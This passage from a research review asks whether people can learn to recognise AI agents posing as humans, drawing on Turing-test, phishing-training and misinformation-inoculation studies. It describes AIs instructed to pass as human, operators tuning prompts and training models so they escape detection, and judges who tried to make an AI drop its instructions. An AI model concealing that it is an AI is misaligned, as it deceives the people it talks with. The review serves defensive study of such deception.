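In *Detecting AI Impostors*, Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) tested a game with American middle school students at a summer camp. Three to five students chat under code names with an equal number of AI agents, each imitating one of the students. After every 100-second round, the students vote on who is an AI. Before the second day's games, the students filled in worksheets about their slang and interests, which the researchers used to make the agents more like them. Even so, the share of votes that correctly went to an AI rose from 79.3% on the first day to 86.7% on the second.

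The 79.3% is only about 19 percentage points above chance. In a game with three students and three agents, a student who voted at random for one of the other five players would pick an AI 60% of the time. Each student could also easily spot the agent that was pretending to be them.

The improvement may be real, but the evidence is mixed. A simple comparison of the two days could not rule out chance (p = 0.10), while a second analysis that allowed for differences between players found significantly better voting on the second day. Two researchers who read the full transcripts recognised the AIs about 92% of the time on both days, so the second day's agents were probably not easier to spot. But without an untrained group, it is unclear how much the students learned about AI and how much about the game. They also coordinated their votes more, and a student who follows the group can score better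 without becoming more skilled.

The share of students' messages that used something the AI couldn't know also rose, from 3% to 15%. One student, for example, asked what colour the wall was. This worked because the students were in the same room, which people usually don't share with a caller or a stranger online.

*Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2026) compared students who read a written tip with an untrained group. Fifty psychology students read 20 written exchanges between a doctor and a patient. A person had played the patient in half of the exchanges, and GPT-4o had in the other half. Half the students first read a four-sentence tip explaining that computers tend to be more formal, avoid "um" and "ah", avoid repeating words, and sometimes give longer answers.

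| | No tip | Tip |
|---|---|---|
| AI patients called AI | 32.2% | 51.7% |
| Human patients called AI | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| All answers correct | 55.0% | 68.3% |
| Sensitivity (d'), calculated from these rates | 0.30 | 1.06 |

After receiving the tip, people identified more AIs and did not mistake more humans for AIs, so they became better at telling the two apart. This is the most encouraging result for a short lesson on conversation. The lesson on synthetic faces, by contrast, made people more suspicious of humans.

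But the tip suited the test unusually well, because the researchers had written it after studying conversations with virtual patients. The lesson on each image generator also worked best because it suited the test. The human patients seem to have been speaking aloud, which would explain their "ums". An operator could remove that difference by telling the AI to hesitate now and then.

Results from reading conversations may still apply to live ones. Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges* (2025), compared students who questioned a human or an AI themselves with students who read the transcripts afterwards. The questioners were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, a difference that could be due to chance. In theory, the questioners had a large advantage. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains that a reader has only the evidence in the text, while a questioner can follow up a surprising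 answer or return to a contradiction. The students seem to have made little use of this advantage, so a lesson could teach them to ask such follow-up questions.

### Teaching people what to notice

The online team experiment by Yan and colleagues shows that the cues people use to identify an AI can be unreliable. Participants briefly explained why they thought each teammate was a human or an AI. When they suspected an AI, they tended to mention quick replies, repetition or a scripted manner. The researchers then measured such features in the chats and checked how well they matched the teammates' real identities.

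Reply speed was a poor cue. In groups of two humans and one AI, it did not reliably distinguish the AI from the humans, and across all the groups slower replies were a sign of an AI. People were also more likely to think a teammate was human if the teammate wrote conversationally, but the AIs scored higher on conversational style than the humans did.

The AIs did differ from the humans in other ways, using fewer function words, such as "the" and "of", a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone. The researchers' statistical model picked out the AI in 95.3% of the groups with two humans and one AI, and in 96.6% when it ignored timing. It also gave the AI a higher score than a human in 98.3% of possible pairings.

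It isn't clear that people could learn to do the same. People can't count function words while discussing what to do after a plane crash, one of the tasks. A person might notice an unusually cheerful tone, but many humans are cheerful too. The model combined many weak signs across a whole conversation, and Yan and colleagues did not test whether people could be taught to spot any of them.

Lessons might work better if they taught people which signs to ignore. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a Turing test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. After each question, the judges said which respondent they thought was human and why. In their final verdicts, 17 of the 36 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

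The researchers sorted the explanations into five kinds. The score in the table is the number of correct judgements minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total number of judgements. It is 1 if every judgement is right and 0 if people are guessing.

| Basis of the judgement | Judgements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Personal details, such as memories, feelings and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
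| Known strengths and weaknesses of AI | 24 | 0.29 |
| Experience of the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on language were wrong far more often than right, usually because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Half the judges started with this approach. Leaving out the judgements based on language raises the score from −0.02 to about 0.13. Teaching people not to judge by language might therefore stop them from being misled, but they would still do only slightly better than chance. The score for knowledge of AI looks more promising, though it comes from 24 judgements and could be due to chance (p = 0.059).

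### Teaching people what to ask

In the Turing tests by Jones and Bergen, judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the other party's day or job. In half the games they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful. This makes sense, because language models have learned from a great deal of writing about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind.

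The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried to make the AI abandon its instructions, but few judges did either. Judges also tended to be right when they based their decision on how directly the other party handled questions, or on whether it didn't know something an AI would know.

It's unclear whether teaching people to make odd requests would help because, as Jones and Bergen point out, the judges who made them may just have been better at spotting AIs. Another of their findings supports this explanation. The university students did better than the online participants with all but one type of question, so their advantage didn't come mainly from asking different things. To find out whether the questions themselves help, researchers would have to tell randomly chosen judges to use them.

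Questions that help people recognise an AI can also go out of date. In an earlier public test, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), questions about humour or human experiences were among those most often linked to correct judgements. By the later test, questions about human experiences were among the least useful. The two tests had different formats and players, so the change may not be due only to better models. Still, someone who had learned the best questions of 2023 would have been poorly prepared for the later test.

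Questions about shared knowledge may remain useful for longer, because an AI that lacks the information can't make up for it by writing more naturally. The school students could ask about the room, and university students could ask each other about campus life. But the method works only when the other party claims to have something in common with the person asking, and even then an agent may have looked up the answer.

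### Does practice help?

The best evidence that practice helps comes from the 2023 test, in which nearly 2,000 people played on a public website. In each game, they chatted for up to five minutes and then decided whether they had been talking to a human or an AI. Players who had completed more games were more accurate, and so were players who said they knew more about language models. The difference in accuracy by knowledge was mostly between people who said they knew nothing about the models and people who said they knew at least something.

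Experienced players were better at recognising humans as well as AIs, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. That matters because about 83% of the games that Jones and Bergen analysed were against an AI, and a player could have scored well by always answering "AI".

Still, this doesn't show that teaching works, because the players chose how much to play and how much to learn about AI. Nearly half played only once, and 88% played fewer than four games. People who were good at the game may have enjoyed it more and kept playing, in which case they would have been more accurate even without the practice. People who know about language models may also differ from others in age, interest or patience. The analysis adjusted for some differences between players, but it could not balance the rest as random assignment tends to.

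Players may also have learned to recognise the particular characters in the game. One version of GPT-4 passed as human in 43% of players' first games and, calculated from the reported totals, in about 28% of later games. The most convincing version passed in 51% of first games and roughly 44% of later ones, a drop that could be due to chance. Practice may therefore help least against the most convincing AIs.

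Later tests cast more doubt on the effect. Jones and Bergen's more recent experiments found no consistent benefit from knowing about language models. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) reports that judges in a similar test got worse at detecting the AI over successive rounds. The students in *Judging the Judges* each read 50 transcripts without learning whether they had been right, and didn't improve. Feedback may explain the difference, since the Czech readers who learned their results after each pair of texts did improve. The school students also saw who had been an AI at the end of each game.

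### Operators can change faster than lessons

Teaching people to recognise an AI by its manner works only if the operator doesn't change that manner. In the 2023 test, GPT-4's success rate ranged from 6% to 50% depending on its prompt. The best prompt was a slightly edited version of one that had succeeded 39% of the time, changed mainly to make the AI less informal. Jones and Bergen found it hard to predict which edits would work, but an operator running thousands of conversations can try several versions and keep the one that people question least.

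Operators no longer need to know much about how to make an AI seem human. In the Finnish test, the researchers described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2, asked it to write its own instructions, and added only a rule to match the length of the human's answers. Earlier models needed a person to invent a character for them.

Developers can also train a model directly to seem human. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes a model trained with a reward for seeming human. Human judges found its Reddit messages significantly more convincing than those the model wrote before this training. In principle, such training can remove any sign that judges rely on, including signs the public has been taught to notice.

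Teachers are much slower than operators, because they have to update the lesson and reach millions of people, while an operator only has to change a few sentences. People in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* noticed signs such as a face that never moved or an agent that kept repeating their phrases, and developers want to fix these faults for ordinary customers anyway.

### Asking directly and staying unsure

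This argument applies best to operators who want to deceive. Many agents aren't disguised, and people can sometimes recognise one by simply asking. The agent that rang Gooley about a solar battery admitted to being an AI because its instructions told it to. In the Turing tests, people asked directly in 19% of games, but the AIs had been instructed to pass as human, as had the AI teammates in the experiment by Yan and colleagues.

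Asking callers whether they are AIs helps more when more AIs answer honestly. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 callers, 500 are AIs and 400 of those admit it when asked. Of the 600 callers who say they are human, 100 are AIs, so the chance that such a caller is an AI falls from 50% to 17%. If no AI admits it, the chance stays at 50%.

A lesson that teaches people to ask whether they are talking to an AI would also have to teach them how to interpret the answer. A "yes" is strong evidence, although a few people in the 2023 test pretended to be AIs for fun. A "no" is much weaker evidence that the speaker is human, because the AIs that give this answer are the ones whose operators chose to hide them. People who learn only to ask could end up trusting a dishonest agent more than if they had never asked.

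Teaching people to doubt that they are talking to a human may also help. In UC San Diego's account of the Turing tests, Jones said that people should be much less confident that strangers they meet online are human. This advice still applies after an operator edits an AI's prompt. Feedback can help people learn this doubt, since in the study by Milička and colleagues, feedback taught readers when their own judgement was unreliable.

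Lessons that teach people to doubt need to be tested differently from lessons that teach them to detect AI. Researchers would have to check whether people are most confident when they are right, and whether they are willing to answer "not sure". They could not rely on asking people whether the lesson had made them more confident. In the Finnish test, judges who asked about personal details were less confident in their final verdict, even though those questions worked better than judging the language.

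## Do the gains last, and do they appear in everyday life?

In most of the experiments so far, people knew they were looking for something false or artificial, and researchers tested them soon after the lesson. Phishing training shows how people do without those advantages. Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails, without saying when, and record who clicks the link. Anyone who clicks sees a page that explains the mistake and how to avoid it. Trials of this method, called embedded training, provide the best evidence on whether a lesson helps people notice a disguised sender while they are busy with something else. These trials used emails, not conversations with AI agents, so they apply to agents only by analogy.

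### A large trial in a hospital system

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre, who each received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. The hospital used ten emails in all and sent them to different groups in different orders, so that a run of easy emails at the end would not look like learning.

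The hospital also randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of lesson or to no lesson. Each lesson was either a page of tips or an interactive exercise with questions, and it covered either phishing in general or the email that had just fooled the person. Employees assigned no lesson saw only an error page when they clicked. The click rates in the table are averages for the ten emails, counting each equally. The other columns show what people did when a lesson appeared.

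| Lesson after clicking | Average click rate | Lessons closed at once | Median time on the page | Lessons completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (error page) | 13.8% | – | – | – |
| General tips | 12.2% | 40% | 7 seconds | 33% |
| General interactive exercise | 11.9% | 51% | 0 seconds | 16% |
| Tips about the email | 12.0% | 37% | 10 seconds | 24% |
| Interactive exercise about the email | 12.1% | 44% | 6 seconds | 24% |

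Training lowered the click rate by 1.7 percentage points on average, and the four kinds of lesson did about equally well. The wording of the email mattered far more, since 1.8% of people clicked on a notice about resetting a password and 30.8% clicked on a message about holiday policy. The share of staff who had clicked at least once rose from about 10% after the first month to 56% after the eighth, and hundreds of people clicked on the last email after avoiding the previous seven.

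One reason for the small gain is that embedded training teaches only people who click, and in a typical test about one in ten did, so the four trained groups included many people who had never seen a lesson. The 1.7 points measure the benefit of running such a programme, which is what an employer wants to know, but understate what a lesson might do for someone who studies it.

Few people studied the lessons. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only about 24% of all sessions. They completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones, so they don't seem to have grown tired of the lessons. Ho and colleagues suggest that people had other work to do.

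People who had finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than people who had received one but not finished it. But careful people may be more likely both to finish a lesson and to avoid phishing emails. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who chose to finish a page of tips did no better than those who closed it. However, finishing the interactive lesson meant answering every question, so it may have singled out more careful people than scrolling to the end of a page did. To settle the matter, an employer would have to get a random half of the staff to finish the lesson.

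### Results from other workplaces

One large trial found signs that training did harm. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, sent eight simulated emails over 15 months to each of 14,733 employees of a company with logistics, finance and transport businesses. Half the employees saw a lesson if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password on the fake site, and the other half saw none. The group with lessons went on to do something dangerous in response to about 4.6% of the emails, compared with 3.7% for the other group. They also clicked more often, 3,593 times against 3,087.

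One possible reason is that the lessons gave people a false sense of security, so they had less reason to be careful. In a later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 employees of a Swiss company, most of whom had failed at least two tests. Some thought the simulated emails were real attacks and that the lesson page meant the company's IT department had stopped them. Others had learned that mistakes in these tests had no consequences.

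In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the records of 19,341 university staff who received up to 17 simulated emails between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't. Most of the gap came from lasting differences between people, such as their jobs or general caution. After adjusting for these, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

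These records can't show whether the lesson caused the increase, because everyone who clicked saw one. They suggest that the lessons taught little about the tactics that had fooled people. By the higher estimate, the increase was about 11 points when the next email used the same tactics, such as urgency or a financial offer, and 4 points when it shared none of them. If people had learned to recognise the tactics they had just fallen for, the increase should have been smaller when the next email reused them. The increase nearly disappeared after lesson pages that dealt with emotions or mental shortcuts and also urged people to report suspicious emails. But the university did not choose the pages at random, so other differences between the campaigns may explain this.

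Making the lesson compulsory did not produce a clear gain either. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. About half watched videos and took a quiz, and nearly all the rest did the same and also practised on sample emails. Each person received one simulated phishing email within three months of the training. About 10.5% of trained employees clicked, compared with 9.8% of untrained employees, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The practice exercises made no significant difference.

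This trial's weakness is that its untrained group had only 462 people, because the company needed most of its staff to take the course for legal reasons. Calculations from the reported click rates show that training could have lowered clicks by up to about 2 percentage points. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit, but it couldn't have detected one as small as the hospital's.

The most encouraging figures come from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), which followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies owned by one European group through a year of monthly email tests. Anyone who fell for an email had to finish a short lesson before going back to normal work. The share of emails that fooled employees dropped from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

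However, Tóth and colleagues describe no untrained group, and their 31 emails fooled anywhere from 0% to 36% of recipients. If the January emails were harder to spot than the December ones, that could explain much of the fall. The researchers also report that about 70% of people who fell for one email never fell for another. That is only slightly higher than the 64.5% of all employees who never fell for any, even though people had less of the year left to make a second mistake.

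*Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* (Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues, 2026), a small trial in a Norwegian hospital, tested a message instead of a lesson. The message appeared in a security questionnaire and was meant to make staff uncomfortable about any gap between their beliefs and their behaviour. When a simulated phishing email followed, 14 of the 32 people who had seen the message clicked (44%), compared with 22 of the 34 who had filled in the questionnaire without it (65%). With so few people, the difference could be due to chance. The email also came immediately after the message, so the trial could not show whether any benefit would last.

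### How quickly inoculation wears off

Phishing trials show how people behave at work but reveal little about how fast a gain shrinks. Experiments on inoculation against misinformation have measured this more directly. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 participants, who were tested straight after the lesson, about nine days later or about 29 days later.

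The experiments used three kinds of lesson. In one, people read a text that prepared them for a misleading petition against the scientific consensus on climate change, and were tested on whether reading the petition changed their estimate of how many scientists agree. In another, they played *Bad News*, a game in which players spread invented misinformation on a simulated social network, and rated how reliable they found misleading posts. In the third, they watched a short video about emotional language and were tested on whether they could tell manipulative posts from neutral ones.

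The table gives the effect sizes. The people in the last column had a second lesson, or booster, after eight or nine days.

| Lesson | At once | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video (last experiment) | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.44 (best of three boosters) |

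The average reader of the text outscored about 77% of the untrained people at first, but only 61% after 29 days. The game lost more than two-thirds of its effect in nine days. The video had a smaller initial effect but kept 78% of it for a month, according to the last experiment. However, Maertens and colleagues say in their discussion that the video's effect lost significance within two weeks, so how long it lasts is less certain than the table suggests.

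The text's effect may have lasted well because the text dealt with one claim that later appeared in the test. A lesson about AI agents could be as specific if it described a particular scam, such as a call from someone posing as a relative who urgently needs money. More general advice about manipulation would be more like the game and the video.

Maertens and colleagues also tried to find out why the effects shrink. They gave people a multiple-choice test on the lesson and asked how motivated they were to defend themselves against misinformation. Memory predicted resistance better than motivation did. Boosters improved memory but left motivation about the same.

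Of the three video boosters, one repeated the original video, one only warned people of the danger of misinformation, and one explained again how to spot emotional manipulation without repeating the warning. After 29 days, the effect was 0.23 without a booster, 0.25 with the repeated video, 0.26 with the warning alone and 0.44 with the explanation, so a reminder of the danger added almost nothing.

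The boosters' advantage is partly due to timing, since people who received one had their latest lesson 20 days before the final test, while the others had theirs 29 days before. In the text experiment, the gap between people with and without a booster could also have been due to chance. It is still unclear what boosters would do over a year, or for people who don't have a researcher inviting them back.

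In other studies, how long the gains lasted varied. Ho and colleagues' review describes studies in which phishing quiz scores fell back to their starting level within four or five months, and one in which the gain disappeared after a month. In the German trial of lateral reading and online searching, the trained groups no longer did clearly better after two weeks. People who had learned to recognise AI-made faces scored about as well five months later, but that study had no untrained group for comparison.

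### Forgetting, inattention and unread lessons

A lesson can fail to help weeks later for at least three reasons. People may have forgotten it, they may remember it but not think of it when a message arrives, or they may never have taken it in. The first problem calls for repeating the content, the second for reminding people at the right moment, and the third for getting them to do the lesson at all.

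Lain and colleagues' 2024 trial at the Swiss company did the most to separate the effect of the lesson from that of the reminder. They sent 4,554 employees three simulated phishing emails, at least two weeks apart. Some of those who entered their login details on the fake site saw a lesson. Others received only an email the next morning, telling them that they had failed a test and would have to take training if they failed another. A control group was told nothing. The table covers people who fell for at least one of the first two emails.

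| What people received after failing | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Lesson | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Email the next morning | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The email worked at least as well as the lesson, although it taught people nothing about recognising phishing. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit of embedded training comes from the reminder. Their interviews support this, since even people who had failed several tests said the lesson taught them nothing new. Compulsory training did not significantly help those who had failed twice.

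The numbers are small, however. The 7.9% in the control group were only ten people. Besides reminding people, the email threatened them with training, and a second failure brought another email with their manager copied in. Some of the improvement may have come from people not wanting to look careless in front of their manager, a pressure that a public campaign can't apply.

The earlier 15-month study provides stronger evidence that attention matters. Lain and colleagues added a warning to the top of the simulated emails for two-thirds of the employees. People without warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for those who saw a short warning and 1,289 for those who saw a detailed one. A one-sentence warning that the email looked suspicious therefore cut clicks by about two-thirds, and listing the reasons added no significant benefit. The employees evidently could avoid most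 of these emails when prompted to look closely. But in real use, software has to detect a suspicious email before it can add a warning, whereas the researchers attached theirs to every test email those employees received.

Maertens and colleagues found that reminding people of the danger added almost nothing, while the Swiss employees benefited from an email that did little else. The results probably differ because the researchers tested people differently. Participants in the inoculation experiments had to rate posts for reliability or manipulation, which put them on their guard, so any decline in their performance would come from forgetting the lesson. The employees were dealing with ordinary email and had to become suspicious by themselves. An experiment that asks people to look for manipulation can therefore measure forgetting but will miss most of the loss of alertness.

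The table shows which causes each study could detect.

| Study | Unread lessons | Loss of alertness | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Yes, from time on the page and completion | Not separately | No |
| Lain and colleagues, 15-month study | No | Yes, by adding warnings | No |
| Lain and colleagues, 2024 trial | Partly, from interviews | Yes, by sending some people only an email | No |
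| Rozema and Davis | Partly, from course completion | No | No, with one test email per person |
| Tóth and colleagues | No, because the lesson was compulsory | No | No, without an untrained group |
| Maertens and colleagues | Partly, from an immediate memory test | No, because the test put people on guard | Yes |

Forgetting is hard to detect at work. Ho and colleagues found that hospital staff who had taken the compulsory yearly course in the past month clicked on phishing emails about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier. This could mean that the course never helped, or that it helped and the benefit didn't fade. No staff were exempt from the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. Ho and colleagues favour the first explanation because earlier studies had found that such knowledge fades within months. They think organisations would probably gain more from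 technical protection, such as logins that don't work on fake sites.

### How far phishing resembles contact with an AI agent

In both phishing emails and calls from undisclosed AI agents, someone hides who they are, the target is usually busy, and most of the other messages and calls that day are genuine. The findings on attention and unread lessons are therefore likely to carry over. People who close a lesson that their employer has put on their screen are unlikely to finish an optional one about AI agents, and they probably won't think of it when the phone rings weeks later. Members of the public also have no security department to send them monthly tests. A short national campaign would probably do no better in daily life than the hospital's programme.

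The content of the lessons carries over less well. Phishing lessons teach people to look for signs such as a wrong address or a link that leads somewhere unexpected, and a phone call has neither. The lessons also don't help people tell whether the sender is an AI.

Success is also harder to define with AI agents than in a phishing test, where the mistake is a single click that a computer can count. An agent may win someone's trust over many messages without any single reply being a mistake. None of these trials shows how trained people would do in a conversation that lasts a week.

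The biggest difference is that an agent can reply. Someone writing a phishing email has to guess in advance which story will work, and at the hospital one story worked 17 times as often as another. An agent can try another story if the first fails, or offer a reassuring explanation if the person sounds doubtful. The person can also ask the agent questions, but the students in the Turing test described earlier gained little from doing so.

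Many people also receive the same phishing email, so one alert person can protect colleagues who have forgotten their training. Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails and found that their reports could reveal a new attack within minutes. In nine of the 17 cases that Rozema and Davis could analyse at the financial technology company, somebody reported the email before anybody clicked on it. Reporting would work less well against an agent that tells each person a different story, although a report could still identify the telephone number or account it was using.

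## Does training make people distrust what is genuine?

Training can make people distrust genuine news and people, but researchers disagree about how often it does. Most of the dispute concerns inoculation games and news stories, so it applies to AI agents only by analogy. If a lesson only made people more suspicious, they would mistake many humans for AIs, and where AIs are rare, most of their accusations would be wrong.

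### The reanalysis of two games

The dispute began when Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed data from five papers on two games, in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (2023). In *Bad News* and the shorter *Go Viral!*, which is about COVID-19, players spread invented misinformation to learn how it works. Participants rated true and false news items on a seven-point scale before and after playing. The original researchers had mostly compared average ratings, and in two of the papers they had left true items out of the main analysis or out of the paper.

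Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used signal detection theory to separate sensitivity, which they call discrimination, from response bias. They first counted a rating of 2 or more as believing an item, then 3 or more, and so on up the scale. Each cut-off gives a share of true items believed and a share of false items believed, and these pairs form a curve. They measured discrimination as the area under this curve, which is roughly the chance that a person rates a random true item above a random false one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. They measured bias on a scale from −1 (believes everything) to 1 (believes nothing).

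The table shows three of the experiments. Control groups played Tetris or did nothing.

| Experiment | Group | People | Discrimination, before and after | Lean towards "false", before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 2019 | Players | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, 2020 | Players | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| *Bad News*, 2020 | Control | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
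| *Go Viral!*, 2021 | Players | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021 | Control | 235 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

After the games, players were clearly more inclined to answer "false", while the control groups hardly changed. Discrimination between true and false items rose by 0.02 or 0.03 among players and by 0.01 or 0.02 in the control groups. The 2019 experiment had no control group. Its true items were headlines from major news events, which most people believed before they played, and the researchers made up the false ones.

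An independent test, *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, had the same result with Canadian undergraduates. Players became more inclined to call posts false but got little or no better at distinguishing true posts from false ones. The researchers could not tell whether the posts seemed less true to players or players had only become less willing to give high ratings.

### The reply from inoculation researchers

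Simchon and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by pooling 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos helped people tell true items from false ones, without making them more sceptical in general. Stafford found this fairly persuasive but pointed out that all the data came from the research group's own experiments. If those experiments shared a flaw, such as false items that were unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them would not remove it.

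*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* also found little sign of added distrust. One of its lessons made people slightly better at spotting false statements in favour of delaying climate action (effect size 0.11) and barely changed their judgement of true statements. That analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not planned it as their main test.

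### Media literacy and other lessons

A 2025 preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people and compared several kinds of intervention. Inoculation and media literacy teaching both made people stricter about what they accepted as true, but neither significantly improved their ability to tell true information from false. Paying people for correct answers improved that ability without making them stricter.

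The preprint's supplement gives the size of each change in d' and c (here, a higher c means a stronger tendency to judge stories false). The last two columns show what these changes would mean for a hypothetical person who starts with a d' of 1 and no bias, and so believes 69% of true stories and 31% of false ones.

| Intervention | People who received it | Change in d' | Change in c | True stories believed | False stories believed |
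|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | 729 | +0.002 | +0.104 | 65% | 27% |
| Media literacy | 5,015 | +0.078 | +0.106 | 67% | 26% |
| Writing letters to elders | 1,458 | +0.050 | +0.106 | 66% | 26% |
| Payment for correct answers | 1,246 | +0.199 | −0.017 | 73% | 28% |

Media literacy teaching lowers the invented person's belief in false stories by five percentage points and in true stories by two. The person then judges more stories correctly if half of them are false, but if nine in ten are true, the share judged correctly falls from 69% to 67%. Guess and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.7 points from Facebook's tips, based on what Americans actually read. Either way, the effect on everyday judgement is small.

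The preprint also reports that discrimination improved three to four weeks later. But people who had no lesson also improved, by 0.15 after three weeks, and people who had received media literacy teaching improved by about half as much. The delayed improvement is therefore not evidence that the lessons worked.

### Why the analyses disagree

They differ most in the experiments they include. The preprint's main estimate for inoculation is based on 729 people, and the true change in d' could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.13 to 0.14. That is too imprecise to contradict the much larger analysis by Simchon and colleagues. The estimate for media literacy is more precise, and the gain in d' narrowly missed statistical significance.

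The way the preprint's researchers handled rating scales may explain why so few inoculation participants remained. To calculate d', they had to convert ratings into "true" or "false" answers by splitting each scale in the middle. They discarded the middle answers on scales with an odd number of points and left out participants with missing values. Overall, they lost 28% of participants. Many inoculation experiments use seven-point scales, so the loss may have been heaviest in those experiments.

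The choice of news items can also create or hide an effect. An earlier experiment with 1,002 people in India found that *Bad News* clearly improved discrimination (effect size 0.45). But everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and another after it, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and gave half of them the sets in reverse order. Discrimination was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and response bias did not change significantly either.

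Seabrooke and colleagues acknowledge that their test had no control group and that each set contained only two true headlines, so one unusual story could sway the result. They also recruited only enough people to detect an effect of about 0.30, so they could have missed a smaller gain.

Part of the disagreement is about how large a gain has to be to matter. Seabrooke and colleagues dismiss an effect of 0.06 among 516 Swedish pupils as negligible, although it was statistically significant. An analysis of 37,025 people can detect gains that small, so Simchon and colleagues could be right that discrimination improves, and their critics could also be right that players would hardly notice.

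An older meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, also favoured inoculation, but only 12 of its 42 studies measured how well people told true from false. Seabrooke and colleagues note that the older meta-analysis, like the 2023 reanalysis, found mostly lower ratings for real news in the studies the two have in common.

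Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay have begun an analysis that could help settle this question. They plan to calculate d' and c in the same way for every experiment, using each participant's original answers (*How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?*, 2024). In June 2025, they presented a first set of 13 experiments, none of which tested an inoculation game, and said it was not yet clear whether interventions improve discrimination or just make people more sceptical (*Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, 2025).

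On present evidence, lessons about misinformation probably make people somewhat more sceptical of everything, and any gain in their ability to tell true from false is small. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that *Bad News* does little to improve this ability because it hardly shows players what true news looks like. Some of the tactics it warns about, such as polarising language, also appear in reputable newspapers. A lesson on AI agents could make the same mistake if it listed signs of an AI, such as quick or formal replies, without showing how many humans reply that way. The intelligence analysts' lesson on AI-made images avoided this mistake by including flawed real photographs, and the analysts did not become worse at recognising genuine ones.

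### Do people need to be more suspicious?

People already err towards doubting news, so extra scepticism would do more harm than if they were too trusting. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay's earlier meta-analysis, found that people make larger errors on true stories than on false ones (effect size 0.32), a pattern in 203 of 303 results. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave true news an average of 0.60 and false news 0.36, so their ratings were off by 0.40 for true news and 0.36 for false news. They were especially doubtful of news that went against their politics. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more to gain from getting people to accept true news than from making them reject more false news.

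Some brief interventions can add to this doubt. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. Participants then rated three true and two false claims on a four-point scale.

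Most of the posts made Americans and Poles more doubtful of true claims. But the usual tips for spotting fake news did not significantly increase this doubt in either country, and they lowered Americans' ratings of false claims by 0.14 points. Tips for spotting biased reporting, which Hoes and colleagues had designed to cause less distrust, raised doubt about true claims by 0.10 points in the United States and 0.16 in Poland. None of the posts had a significant effect in Hong Kong. General trust in institutions such as journalism and science hardly changed, and all the effects among Americans had disappeared after a week.

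In typed chat, by contrast, Yan and colleagues' participants were reluctant to call anyone an AI, so a little more suspicion might not hurt them. Pfänder and Altay note that people tend to believe what others tell them in person, perhaps because most of it is true, but may not expect most news to be true. Phone calls may be different. When Heiding and colleagues played people recordings of scam calls, the listeners recognised fewer than half of the human callers as human, so a lesson that made them more suspicious could do harm.

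### How often would an accusation be right?

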